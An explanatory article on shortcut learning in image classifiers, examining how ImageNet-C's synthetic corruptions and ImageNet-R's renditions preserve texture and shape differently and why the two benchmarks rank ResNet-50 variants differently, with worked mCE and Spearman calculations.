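# Do ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R reward shortcuts, and why do they rank image classifiers differently?

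## Shortcuts, texture and testing on unfamiliar images

Researchers use two collections of images, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, to test how well image classifiers handle pictures unlike those they learned from. A classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. ImageNet-C consists of ordinary photographs that an algorithm has blurred, speckled with noise or otherwise damaged. ImageNet-R consists of drawings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. Both take their labels from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs on which researchers have trained and compared classifiers since the early 2010s.

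### ImageNet and its score

The commonly used version of ImageNet comes from a yearly competition that began in 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* how the organisers chose 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds, and collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines. From 2012, the dataset contained 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation (50 per class) and 100,000 for testing, each with a single label. Models learn from the training photographs, and researchers usually report a model's score on the validation photographs, which it has not seen.

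That score is top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the model's first choice matches the label. Random guessing would score 0.1%. The competition used a more lenient measure, top-5 error, which counts a mistake only when the right label is missing from the model's five best guesses. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) defines both top-1 and top-5 error.

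Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) write in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that top-1 accuracy is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition. The best of the ten models they tested matched the original label on 91.3% of the validation photographs that contain an ImageNet object. They also relabelled the whole validation set by hand, with help from AI models, and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. A difference of about a point between the top models may therefore have little to do with recognising objects. ImageNet-C reuses the validation photographs and their labels, so it has the same mistakes.

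### One score, several possible rules

Even with perfect labels, a high score on familiar photographs would not show how the model reached its answers. A cue is any property of an image that a model can use to predict the label, and several cues can lead to the same answers. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. In every training picture, a star sat at the top right or bottom left, and a moon at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so a network could sort the pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels or by position. Testing it on new pictures with the same pattern could not show which rule it had learned. The network had learned position, and when the experimenters moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing.

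ImageNet's validation photographs have a similar weakness, because the organisers collected them by the same procedure as the training photographs. If the cows in the training set stand on grass, the cows in the validation set do too, so a model that detects grass will score well on both.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) described a real case in PASCAL VOC 2007, a smaller collection of 9,963 photographs. It compared a deep neural network with an older kind of classifier that uses Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small image regions. Both were highly accurate on the test photographs, including those of horses. The paper then traced individual decisions to the pixels that contributed most to them. Those pixels were on the horse and its rider for the network, but in the bottom left corner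 for the older classifier, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's source tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's evidence for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag barely changed the network's output for horses, but the network recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding at the edges of the picture.

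The source tag is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails under conditions in which the intended object is still recognisable. A horse is still plainly a horse without the tag, so a classifier that misses it has failed at the task. If a photograph is blurred to an even grey, nobody can recognise the horse in it, so a model's failure on that image doesn't show whether the model relies on a shortcut.

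### What an unfamiliar test set adds

Researchers change the images to distinguish between the rules a model might be using. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set contains images that differ systematically from the training images, while the labels keep their meaning. Geirhos and colleagues give three criteria for a good OOD test set. The images must differ clearly from the training data. They must have a right answer, which rules out testing a photograph classifier on white noise. The test should also be hard for most current models, since researchers learn little from an easy one.

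A model can rely heavily on a shortcut and still score well on an OOD test if the shortcut still works on the test images. In the example of the stars and moons, varying the size of the shapes would defeat a network that counts white pixels but would not affect one that relies on position. *Spawrious* (2023) makes a similar observation about WILDS-FMoW, a satellite-image benchmark. Its test images are unfamiliar because they date from several years after the training images, but the test does not reverse the misleading correlations in the training data.

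Shortcuts are still a problem. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) says standard classifiers, which learn whatever separates one label from another, are liable to fail even under minor distribution shifts. It reports better out-of-distribution results from generative classifiers, which learn what images of each class look like as a whole.

### Texture, shape and spatial frequency

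A photograph of a tabby cat on a windowsill, seen through an insect screen, contains several cues that a classifier could use. The cat's global shape is its whole outline, with two pointed ears, a rounded back and a tail hanging over the sill. Local shape is the form of small parts, such as one ear or the slit of a pupil. Texture is repeated fine surface detail that stays recognisable in a small patch. The two obvious textures here are the fur and the wire mesh. A fingernail-sized piece of the photograph would still show fur or mesh, but nobody could tell from it where the ears were. The colour of the coat and the sill in the background are also cues.

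*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines texture by much the same test, as a pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes, such as honeycomb or dishrags. It defines shape as geometry that does not repeat. This includes local shape, which is all that separates an iPod from a comic book, since both have the same rectangular silhouette. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) defines texture more broadly, to include rapid local variation and fine surface detail as well as repeated patterns. The choice of definition affects results, because under the broader one almost anything that smooths an image also removes texture.

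Spatial frequency describes the same photograph by scale. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of light and dark, and a wave's frequency is the number of light-dark cycles across the picture. Low frequencies carry the coarse layout, here a dark cat-sized mass against a bright window, and high frequencies carry the fine detail. If the screen has 60 upright wires across the width of the picture, the mesh shows up strongly at 60 cycles per width. An image 224 pixels wide, the size that Burgert and colleagues used, can hold at most 112 cycles, since each cycle needs a light pixel and a dark one. Gradual blurring removes the mesh and the hairs of the coat well before it removes the bulk of the cat.

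Texture and high-frequency content overlap but are not the same. A zebra's broad stripes are a texture with a fairly low frequency, and the sharp edge of a cat's ear depends on high frequencies even though it is part of the cat's shape.

### When texture is a fair cue

Texture is a harder case than the source tag because fur is part of what a cat looks like, whereas the tag has nothing to do with horses. For some classes, texture is nearly enough to identify the object. A window screen, for example, is a mesh in a frame, so a model that recognises the mesh has recognised the screen. Fur is a reliable guide to cats in photographs but useless in a pencil outline, which people still easily recognise as a cat. Whether texture is a shortcut therefore depends on the class and on the pictures the model has to handle.

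*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists texture, background and secondary objects among the nonessential features that mislead models. Calling texture nonessential fits the drawn cat but not the window screen. Geirhos and colleagues describe the error more precisely as treating one real attribute of an object as its definition. They show a picture with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin, which standard networks classify as an elephant.

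Early ImageNet results suggested that texture helps classifiers. Russakovsky and colleagues had people grade the 1,000 classes by texture, from none (punching bag) to high (honeycomb), and took the best result that any competition entry from 2012 to 2014 had achieved on each class. After they controlled for object size, average top-5 accuracy was 90.5% on untextured classes and 94.6% on classes with a little texture. Natural objects tend to have more texture than man-made ones, but the gap remained within each group. This is weak evidence about what the models used, because the hardest classes included hooks and water bottles, and shiny or see-through objects may be difficult for reasons other than a lack of texture. Researchers still disagree about how strongly ImageNet models depend on texture. Geirhos and colleagues describe a strong reliance on it, while Burgert and colleagues find that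 convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, depend mainly on local shape.

### The question and its premise

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for frequency shortcuts, which are small sets of spatial frequencies that are enough by themselves for a model to recognise most images of a class. Most of the shortcuts they found corresponded to textures. Classes with such shortcuts did better than other classes on ImageNet-C and worse on ImageNet-R. These results suggest that shortcuts may affect scores on the two tests differently. They do not establish whether texture shortcuts raise scores on ImageNet-C but not on ImageNet-R, or whether that explains why the two tests would rank the same models differently.

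ImageNet-R changes the texture of objects and ImageNet-C preserves it only partly, though both test sets are commonly assumed to leave it in place. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, assembled ImageNet-R from 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, with textures and local image statistics unlike ImageNet's. An embroidered cat, for example, has the texture of thread. ImageNet's own annotators were told to accept only photographs, but some renditions slipped through, and Volkov and colleagues used them as a small test. Among 31,448 validation images with a single valid label, they set apart 410 whose only unusual feature was that they showed a toy, a drawing or some other likeness. All ten models did worse on these than on the single-label images as a whole, by between 1.3 and 9.8 percentage points.

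Some of ImageNet-C's corruptions are blurs, which remove texture. Burgert and colleagues measured this effect on 800 ImageNet photographs. A moderate Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, reduced their combined measure of texture to 35% of its original value and their measure of shape to 66%. They chose the strength of the blur for their own experiment, so the figures do not apply directly to ImageNet-C, but its blurs should also reduce texture more than shape. Wang and colleagues describe texture as largely preserved in ImageNet-C, which overstates how much remains in the blurred images.

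### Two claims that need separate evidence

A test set rewards shortcut reliance if using the shortcut causes a model to score higher on it than it would otherwise. That claim can be true or false whether or not two test sets rank models differently. Researchers often compare rankings with the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and -1 when one is the reverse of the other.

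Suppose three models score 60%, 50% and 40% on ImageNet-C and 40%, 30% and 20% on ImageNet-R, and a texture shortcut accounts for 20 points of each model's ImageNet-C score. ImageNet-C rewards the shortcut, but the two benchmarks still rank the models in the same order because the shortcut raises every ImageNet-C score equally. Now suppose one team trains its model on blurred photographs and another trains its model on cartoons. The first model may well lead on ImageNet-C and the second on ImageNet-R without either using a shortcut, because each was trained on images resembling those in one of the tests.

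Experiments with a known shortcut support this. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports on classifiers trained on coloured handwritten digits, where colour was a misleading guide to the digit. The shifted test set weakened the link between colour and digit. Models that did better on familiar digits also did better on the shifted ones when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on them when many were wrong. The colour shortcut was available in both cases, so its presence alone did not determine whether the models ranked the same on both test sets.

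Disagreement between real test sets is just as hard to interpret without further evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues found that several ways of altering training images improved results on ImageNet-R, but none helped much when models trained on North American shopfronts had to classify French ones. They offered two explanations, both consistent with the scores. The alterations may mainly reduce reliance on texture, or they may be too limited to prepare a model for unfamiliar building styles.

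Wang and colleagues' class comparison addresses whether the benchmarks reward shortcuts. It compares classes within the same model, so it can't establish how models rank against each other. A model can do badly on its shortcut classes in ImageNet-R and still outrank every other model there. Testing whether ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R rank models differently requires scores from many models on both.

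## Which cues survive in ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R

A classifier can only use the cues that remain in an image, and ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R remove different ones. The two datasets also differ in the objects they show, where their images come from and how researchers score them. Any of these differences can change which model ranks higher.

### Making ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, started from the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They chose 15 types of corruption, gave each five levels of severity, and applied every version to every photograph. That makes 75 damaged copies of each photograph, or 3.75 million images in all. The corruptions fall into four families:

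- Noise: Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a coloured version of salt-and-pepper speckle.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion (a moving camera) and zoom (a camera rushing towards the object).
- Weather: snow, frost on the lens, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion (which stretches or squeezes small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

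Some of ImageNet-C's corruption algorithms are randomized, so the fog pattern, for instance, differs from one photograph to the next. Every image in the set has light JPEG compression, including those in the noise and blur families.

The severities range from "negligible to pulverizing", as Hendrycks and Dietterich put it, so some of the images may have lost every usable cue.

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because a model trained on them will look more robust than it is. They supplied four extra corruptions for tuning, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. But Wang and colleagues describe ImageNet-C as a set of 19 corruption types in their study of frequency shortcuts, so an "ImageNet-C" average in one paper may include corruptions that another leaves out.

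### Scoring ImageNet-C

The usual score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. It compares a model's mistakes with those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. For one corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(c,1) + E(c,2) + E(c,3) + E(c,4) + E(c,5)] / [A(c,1) + A(c,2) + A(c,3) + A(c,4) + A(c,5)]

where E(c,s) is the model's top-1 error at severity s and A(c,s) is AlexNet's. The mCE is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Researchers usually write it as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

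*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's error on defocus blur as 82.0%, averaged over the five severities. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network often used as a baseline, gets 61% of these images wrong. Dividing 61 by 82.0 gives a corruption error of about 74%. The published figure is 75%, and rounding in the 61 could explain the difference. Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%.

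Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each classifier's errors by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for instance, hides an object more than a change of brightness does. The division also gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet makes fewer errors. AlexNet's error is 56.5% on brightness and 92.3% on impulse noise, so a five-point gain in accuracy lowers the corruption error by 8.9 points on brightness but only 5.4 on impulse noise.

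Dividing by AlexNet's error can reverse the order of two models. Suppose model A's error rate is 10 points lower than model B's on brightness, model B's is 12 points lower than model A's on impulse noise, and they tie on everything else. Model B has the higher average accuracy, but model A has the better mCE, because A's lead becomes 17.7 points of corruption error (10 divided by 0.565) and B's only 13.0. Because AlexNet did worst on noise and best on the digital family, a point of accuracy on a digital corruption changes the mCE about 1.3 times as much, on average, as a point on a noise corruption.

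Models with similar average accuracy on ImageNet-C can also differ in which corruptions they handle well. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), a network trained with patches of Gaussian noise averaged 44%, and one trained on a mixture of ordinary and painting-like photographs averaged 45%. The first was more accurate on noise (about 43% against 39%) and the second on blur (about 39% against 35%).

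Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's error on clean photographs before dividing. It measures how much a model's error increases under corruption, whereas mCE measures the error on corrupted photographs itself. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of clean photographs and AlexNet 43.5%. ResNet-50 is well ahead of AlexNet on mCE, but its relative mCE is 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%, because it had more accuracy to lose. Which model counts as "more robust" can therefore depend on the measure, even when the images are identical.

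### What the corruptions do to each cue

The table below follows from how the corruptions work. Its entries are descriptions, not measurements, and they apply best to the middle severities.

| Family | Texture | Outline | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Still there, under random speckle | Large contours stay visible | Overall colour stays, single pixels change | Same scene, equally speckled |
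| Blur | Fine texture goes first | Edges soften, the overall form stays | Mostly stays | Same scene, less detail |
| Weather | Snow and frost cover it in places, fog fades it, brightness mostly leaves it | Partly hidden by snow and frost, faint in fog | Often shifts towards white | Same scene, partly hidden or faded |
| Digital | Pixelation and strong JPEG compression remove fine detail, elastic distortion mostly keeps it | Elastic distortion bends it, pixelation makes it jagged | Mostly stays, duller at low contrast | Same scene |

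The background column hardly changes from row to row. A corrupted photograph of a cow on grass still shows grass in the same place, so a model that uses the grass to identify the cow can still do so.

Noise and blur both make fur hard to see. Noise adds speckle on top of the fur, but the hairs are still in the image for a model that can filter out the speckle. Speckle is itself a fine, repeated pattern, so it can also mislead a model that relies on such patterns. Blur removes the hairs, although coarser textures such as a zebra's stripes survive stronger blur. Motion blur smears the image in one direction, so stripes that run the same way remain visible. Zoom blur is weakest at the centre of the picture, where the object often is.

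Elastic distortion is the clearest opposite case, because it bends the outline but leaves most of the texture recognisable within each small patch. AlexNet's error on it is 64.6%, lower than on any of the blurs. This fits the idea that AlexNet uses texture, but Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the strength of each corruption separately, and a stronger distortion would have caused more errors.

Four of the 15 corruptions are blurs, and pixelation and JPEG compression also remove fine detail. ImageNet-C can therefore preserve texture only on average, and that average depends on how many corruptions of each kind it contains.

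Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, point out that ImageNet-C's corruptions alter both texture and shape, so a better score doesn't show that a classifier uses shape more. They made other test images that separate the two cues more cleanly. They cut photographs into a grid of 4, 16 or 64 tiles and shuffled the tiles, which destroys shape but leaves the texture inside each tile intact. To remove texture, they reduced photographs to pure black and white or to filled silhouettes.

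A standard ResNet-50 was tested on altered versions of photographs that it had classified correctly. It was still right on 58% of the shuffled pictures, 17% of the black-and-white ones, 4% of the silhouettes and 57% of the ImageNet-C versions. The gap between shuffled pictures and silhouettes suggests that this network needs texture more than outline. But silhouettes also look less like photographs than shuffled pictures do, and the network may fail on them for that reason alone.

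ImageNet-C's corruptions are all synthetic, so they may not resemble real damage. Hendrycks and colleagues checked this for blur by searching Flickr for ImageNet class names with the word "blurry" and collecting 1,000 photographs covering 100 classes. ResNet-50 got 58.7% of them wrong, compared with an average of 65% on ImageNet-C's four blurs, and the models they tested ranked similarly on both. They made no such comparison for the other three families of corruption.

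### Making ImageNet-R

Hendrycks and colleagues collected the pictures in ImageNet-R rather than generating them with an algorithm. They found most of them on Flickr by searching for the name of a class together with the name of a style, such as "lighthouse cartoon". The styles included graffiti, embroidery, origami, painting, sculpture, tattoo, plush object, toy and video game. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, selected the pictures that showed the class, and graduate students then removed those with wrong labels or more than one possible label. The set also includes line drawings from an older collection, ImageNet-Sketch.

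Hendrycks and colleagues chose ImageNet-R's 200 classes from ImageNet's 1,000, preferring classes that people often depict. They found images of strawberries easier to collect than images of radiators. They also wanted mistakes to be glaring and labels to be reliable. With all 1,000 classes, annotators would have had to tell a drawing of a Norwich terrier from a drawing of a Norfolk terrier. Some fine distinctions remain, since the 200 classes include 31 dog breeds, among them the toy poodle and the standard poodle.

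ImageNet-R's 200 classes are easier than the full ImageNet set, so researchers use ImageNet-200 as the baseline. It consists of ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. ResNet-50's error rate is 23.9% on the full validation set, 7.9% on ImageNet-200 and 63.9% on ImageNet-R. Its error rate on ImageNet-R is therefore 56.0 points higher than on the matching classes, but only 40.0 points higher than on the full validation set.

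As with the relative mCE, a model can have a small gap and still classify poorly. One ResNet-50 in Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison was adversarially trained, meaning that it was trained on images altered by small perturbations chosen to make the model fail. Its gap was only 43.5 points, but its error rates were 25.1% on the photographs and 68.6% on the renditions, both higher than the ordinary ResNet-50's.

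### Which cues survive in a rendition

*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a thesis by one of the makers of ImageNet-R, describes the set as emphasising shape over texture. That is a fair summary of the whole set, but which cues survive varies a great deal with the style of the image.

Cartoons and line drawings lose the most texture, because they replace fur with flat colour or bare paper. A bronze lion has the texture of metal and an origami crane has the texture of folded paper, so the animal's own texture is missing and the material's texture is misleading evidence for a model that relies on texture. Texture survives better in a plush rabbit, whose pile looks something like fur, and in a careful oil painting, which can imitate fur closely.

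In ImageNet-R, shape survives better than texture, but not perfectly. A sculptor may reproduce an animal's proportions exactly, but cartoonists enlarge heads and eyes and make dogs walk upright, and folded paper reduces a body to a few flat planes. A cartoon tiger usually has the right colours, but a pencil drawing or a bronze does not. The background is less likely than in a photograph to be the animal's usual surroundings. It may be blank paper, the skin around a tattoo or the shelf a toy stands on.

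Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, checked how consistently ImageNet-R replaces texture. They labelled 1,000 images from each of several test sets by hand, classing images as natural if they preserved fine-grained texture, as renditions if their texture was flat or simplified, and as ambiguous in cases such as collages. At least 5% of ImageNet-R's images were natural under this rule. That corresponds to about 1,500 of its 30,000 images, on which a texture-reliant model can work much as it does on photographs.

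Natural-looking pictures in rendition test sets may raise scores. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, on natural images only. They tested it on seven rendition sets, including ImageNet-R, before and after removing pictures that their automatic classifiers did not confidently identify as renditions. Its average accuracy fell from 22.0% to 17.8%. A version whose training data included 13 million renditions scored about the same on both (40.5% before and 40.8% after). The natural-looking pictures apparently helped only the model that had not learned from renditions. Because these are averages, the effect on ImageNet-R alone may be larger or smaller. The strict filter also discarded many genuine renditions, which may also have changed the difficulty of the test.

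### ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet

Two related collections remove texture more systematically. One is ImageNet-Sketch, which Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 class names, keeping only black-and-white results. They collected 100 pictures per class and deleted by hand those that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. Where fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies. The set has 50,000 images, 50 per class, like the ImageNet validation set.

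Sketches lose both colour and natural texture, so a model that does badly on them may be missing either cue. They still have some texture, because people draw hair as many parallel strokes. AlexNet classified one sketch of an Afghan hound as a mop, and Wang, Ge and colleagues suggest that the dog's coat looked like the head of a mop. AlexNet's accuracy on the full set of sketches was 12.0%.

Stylized-ImageNet starts from photographs, as ImageNet-C does. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. They used a fast method called AdaIN, which adjusts a network's internal description of the photograph to match the overall statistics of the painting. A photograph of a lemur keeps its layout and most of its large contours, but the fur turns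 into brushstrokes and the colours come from the painting. Because the style is unrelated to the class, neither the brushstrokes nor the colours help to identify the lemur.

To test whether local texture had become uninformative, Geirhos and colleagues used BagNets, networks that can only combine evidence from small patches and cannot relate distant parts of the picture. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, a BagNet reached 86.4% top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 4.2% on stylised ones. Unfamiliarity could explain part of this drop, since an ordinary ResNet-50 also fell, from 92.9% to 16.4%. A better test is to train the networks on stylised images too. ResNet-50 then reached 79.0%, the 33-pixel BagNet 48.9% and a BagNet with patches of 9 by 9 pixels 10.0%. The smallest patches, which hold little besides texture and fragments of edge, were no longer much use for classification.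 The 33-pixel patches were still fairly informative, probably because they can hold local shapes such as an eye or an ear.

### Other differences between the two sets

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R differ in more than texture, and each further difference could affect how models rank.

Every image in ImageNet-C has an undamaged original, so if a model recognises the original but fails on the foggy copy, the fog caused the failure. ImageNet-R has no such pairs. A cartoon lighthouse differs from the lighthouses in ImageNet in style, viewpoint, composition and whatever else Flickr users and the collectors happened to prefer. The 56-point gap for ResNet-50 includes the effects of all these differences, so we can't attribute it to texture alone. Stylized-ImageNet has the advantage that its images have originals, but style transfer changes colour and damages some contours as well as changing texture.

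The two benchmarks also cover different classes. ImageNet-C has all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including window screen and honeycomb, which a model can reasonably recognize by texture. ImageNet-R has 200 classes and omits both, so recognizing them by texture helps only on ImageNet-C. ImageNet-R does include other textured objects, such as the zebra, cheetah, leopard and dalmatian, which have distinctive coats. Scoring ImageNet-C on the same 200 classes would make the comparison fairer, because a model that is unusually good at telling terriers apart could otherwise rank higher on ImageNet-C for reasons unrelated to corruption.

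Researchers usually report mean corruption error (mCE) for ImageNet-C and error or accuracy for ImageNet-R. Because mCE weights some corruptions more heavily than others, it can rank two models in a different order than average accuracy does. Anyone comparing the rankings should therefore compute accuracy on both sets before looking for other explanations.

### A toy model of cue survival

Simple arithmetic shows how texture reliance alone could reverse a ranking. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

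Suppose a classifier decides by texture on a share w of the images and by shape on the remaining share, 1 − w. On clean photographs both cues always give the right answer. On altered images, texture gives the right answer with probability T and shape with probability S. These are the survival rates of the two cues, and the classifier's accuracy is

accuracy = w × T + (1 − w) × S

In a hypothetical example, shape has a survival rate of 0.6 under both corruption and rendition, while texture has a rate of 0.7 under corruption and 0.1 under rendition. One classifier relies mostly on texture (w = 0.8) and another mostly on shape (w = 0.3).

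| Classifier | Corrupted images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly texture (w = 0.8) | 0.56 + 0.12 = 0.68 | 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20 |
| Mostly shape (w = 0.3) | 0.21 + 0.42 = 0.63 | 0.03 + 0.42 = 0.45 |

The texture-reliant classifier scores 5 points higher on corrupted images and 25 points lower on renditions. The accuracy formula can be rearranged as S + w × (T − S), so relying more on texture helps exactly when texture survives better than shape (T > S). Texture can survive well and still not help if shape survives better. If corruption left texture at 0.7 and shape at 0.8, the shape-reliant classifier would lead on both sets, scoring 0.77 against 0.72 on corrupted images.

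The reversal also depends on the mix of corruptions. Suppose texture survival is 0.3 under the four blurs and 0.7 under the other 11 corruptions, while shape survival is 0.6 under all 15. Average texture survival is then 0.593, just below that of shape. The texture-reliant classifier scores 0.595 and the shape-reliant one 0.598, nearly a tie. For the average to return to 0.7, texture survival under the other 11 corruptions would have to be about 0.85. Determining whether ImageNet-C as a whole rewards texture reliance therefore requires measuring how much texture and shape survive its corruptions.

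Real classifiers differ from these two toy classifiers in several ways. They combine cues in one image, and one that normally uses texture may use shape when texture is missing. Misleading texture can do more harm than missing texture, as when a classifier mistakes a bronze lion for a bell. Survival rates also depend on the model, since one trained on blurred photographs can recognise fur that another can't. The toy classifiers are equally accurate on clean photographs, whereas a stronger real model may beat a weaker one on both sets, whichever cues it relies on most. The formula also leaves out colour and background, so it can't describe a model that identifies cows by the grass around them.

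## How far the two rankings disagree

In the toy model, the texture-reliant and shape-reliant classifiers swapped places because of the invented survival rates. Measuring how often real classifiers swap places requires scores on both sets for many models. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) reports such scores for 48 versions of ResNet-50.

All 48 models have the same architecture and learned from ImageNet photographs, altered or not, so only differences in training can explain differences in rank. Gavrikov and Keuper ran every test on one system with the same image preparation because some published scores had come from inconsistent set-ups. For ImageNet-C, they averaged accuracy over 19 corruptions and five severities instead of computing mCE. The ranks and rank correlations below are new calculations from their table of accuracies.

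### Agreement across 48 versions of one network

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R rank the 48 models in broadly similar orders, with a Spearman correlation of 0.70. The two rankings order a quarter of the model pairs differently (282 of 1,128).

Much of the disagreement comes from the 15 adversarially trained models. Without them, the correlation rises to 0.83 and the share of reversed pairs falls to 18%. Within this group, the two rankings are almost unrelated.

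| Test sets compared | Models | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R | All 48 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R | 33 without adversarial training | 0.83 |
| ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R | 15 with adversarial training | 0.03 |
| ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C̄ | All 48 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch | All 48 | 0.86 |
| ImageNet-C and ImageNet-Sketch | All 48 | 0.83 |

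The lower half of the table includes two pairs of similar benchmarks for comparison. ImageNet-C̄ applies ten further corruptions, chosen to look different from the original ones, and it ranks the models almost as ImageNet-C does. The rankings from the two rendition sets agree slightly less closely. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, at 0.70, agree less than either of these pairs.

Texture alone does not easily explain the last row. Sketches keep less natural texture than the plush toys and oil paintings in ImageNet-R. If missing texture were the only reason the rankings differ, ImageNet-Sketch should agree with ImageNet-C less than ImageNet-R does, but it agrees more. Some of the adversarially trained models do well on ImageNet-R and poorly on sketches, so something besides texture must be helping them on ImageNet-R.

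### Which models move

The two rankings agree fairly well at the top. Five of the top six models on ImageNet-C are also in the top six on ImageNet-R, and the same model comes first on both, so someone who only wants the most robust of these networks could use either test. That model is trained with two augmentations. DeepAugment distorts training photographs by passing them through a deliberately damaged image-processing network, and AugMix applies random mixtures of simple edits.

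The biggest differences are further down the rankings. One adversarially trained model ranks 41st on ImageNet-C and 12th on ImageNet-R. It was trained with an l-infinity budget of 1, meaning the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. The model trained only on Stylized-ImageNet ranks 39th on ImageNet-C and 19th on ImageNet-R. Both kinds of training make models rely less on texture.

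Other models rank lower on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-C. SimCLRv2, which was trained mostly without labels by matching altered copies of the same photograph, drops from 22nd to 43rd. A model trained for 180 passes through the data with PixMix, which blends abstract patterns into the training photographs, drops from 5th to 18th.

Differences in rank can exaggerate differences in accuracy where many models have similar scores. On ImageNet-C, the twelve models in 26th to 37th place are within 1.3 percentage points of one another. The adversarially trained model in 41st place is only 2.3 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 in 33rd. On ImageNet-R, it leads the same ResNet-50 by a substantial 4.8 points.

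### A calculation with eight models

Spearman's formula uses only the ranks. With n models and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

The eight models below include several whose rank differs between the two benchmarks. Two of them, the shape-bias and texture-bias augmentation models, were trained on images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. The images were labeled by shape for the first model and by texture for the second. SwAV, like SimCLRv2, learned mostly without labels.

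| Model | ImageNet-C accuracy (rank) | ImageNet-R accuracy (rank) | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 59.5% (1) | 46.8% (1) | 0 |
| PixMix, 180 passes | 53.0% (2) | 40.3% (4) | 4 |
| Shape-bias augmentation | 47.6% (3) | 40.6% (3) | 0 |
| Texture-bias augmentation | 41.8% (4) | 36.8% (6) | 4 |
| SwAV | 41.5% (5) | 30.2% (8) | 9 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 41.1% (6) | 36.2% (7) | 1 |
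| Stylized-ImageNet only | 39.8% (7) | 40.2% (5) | 4 |
| Adversarial training, l-infinity budget 1 | 38.8% (8) | 41.0% (2) | 36 |

The squared differences add up to 58, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 58) / (8 × 63), which is 0.31.

That is less than half the figure for all 48 models, although every score comes from the same table. The adversarially trained model contributes 36 of the 58. Removing it and re-ranking the other seven raises the correlation to 0.71. A paper that compares only a few methods can therefore make the two benchmarks look nearly interchangeable or nearly unrelated, depending on which methods it includes. The figure of 0.70 is also specific to this collection of models, almost a third of which come from one series of adversarial-training experiments.

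### Rank gaps that could be chance

ImageNet-R has 30,000 images, and another 30,000 collected in the same way would give slightly different scores. For a model with 40% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30,000), or about 0.3 percentage points. The difference between two models' scores has a standard error of at most about 0.4 points, since both models are tested on the same images and tend to misclassify the same ones. A gap of less than about 0.8 points could therefore be due to chance.

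The nine models in 10th to 18th place on ImageNet-R are within 0.72 points of each other, so their order means little. The four models in 23rd to 26th place are within 0.03 points, or nine images. PixMix placed 18th but could as easily have placed 10th or 20th, all of which are below its 5th place on ImageNet-C.

ImageNet-C has millions of images, but they are corrupted copies of only 50,000 photographs. If a classifier got either all copies of a photograph right or all of them wrong, the standard error of its accuracy would be about 0.2 percentage points. In practice it should be smaller.

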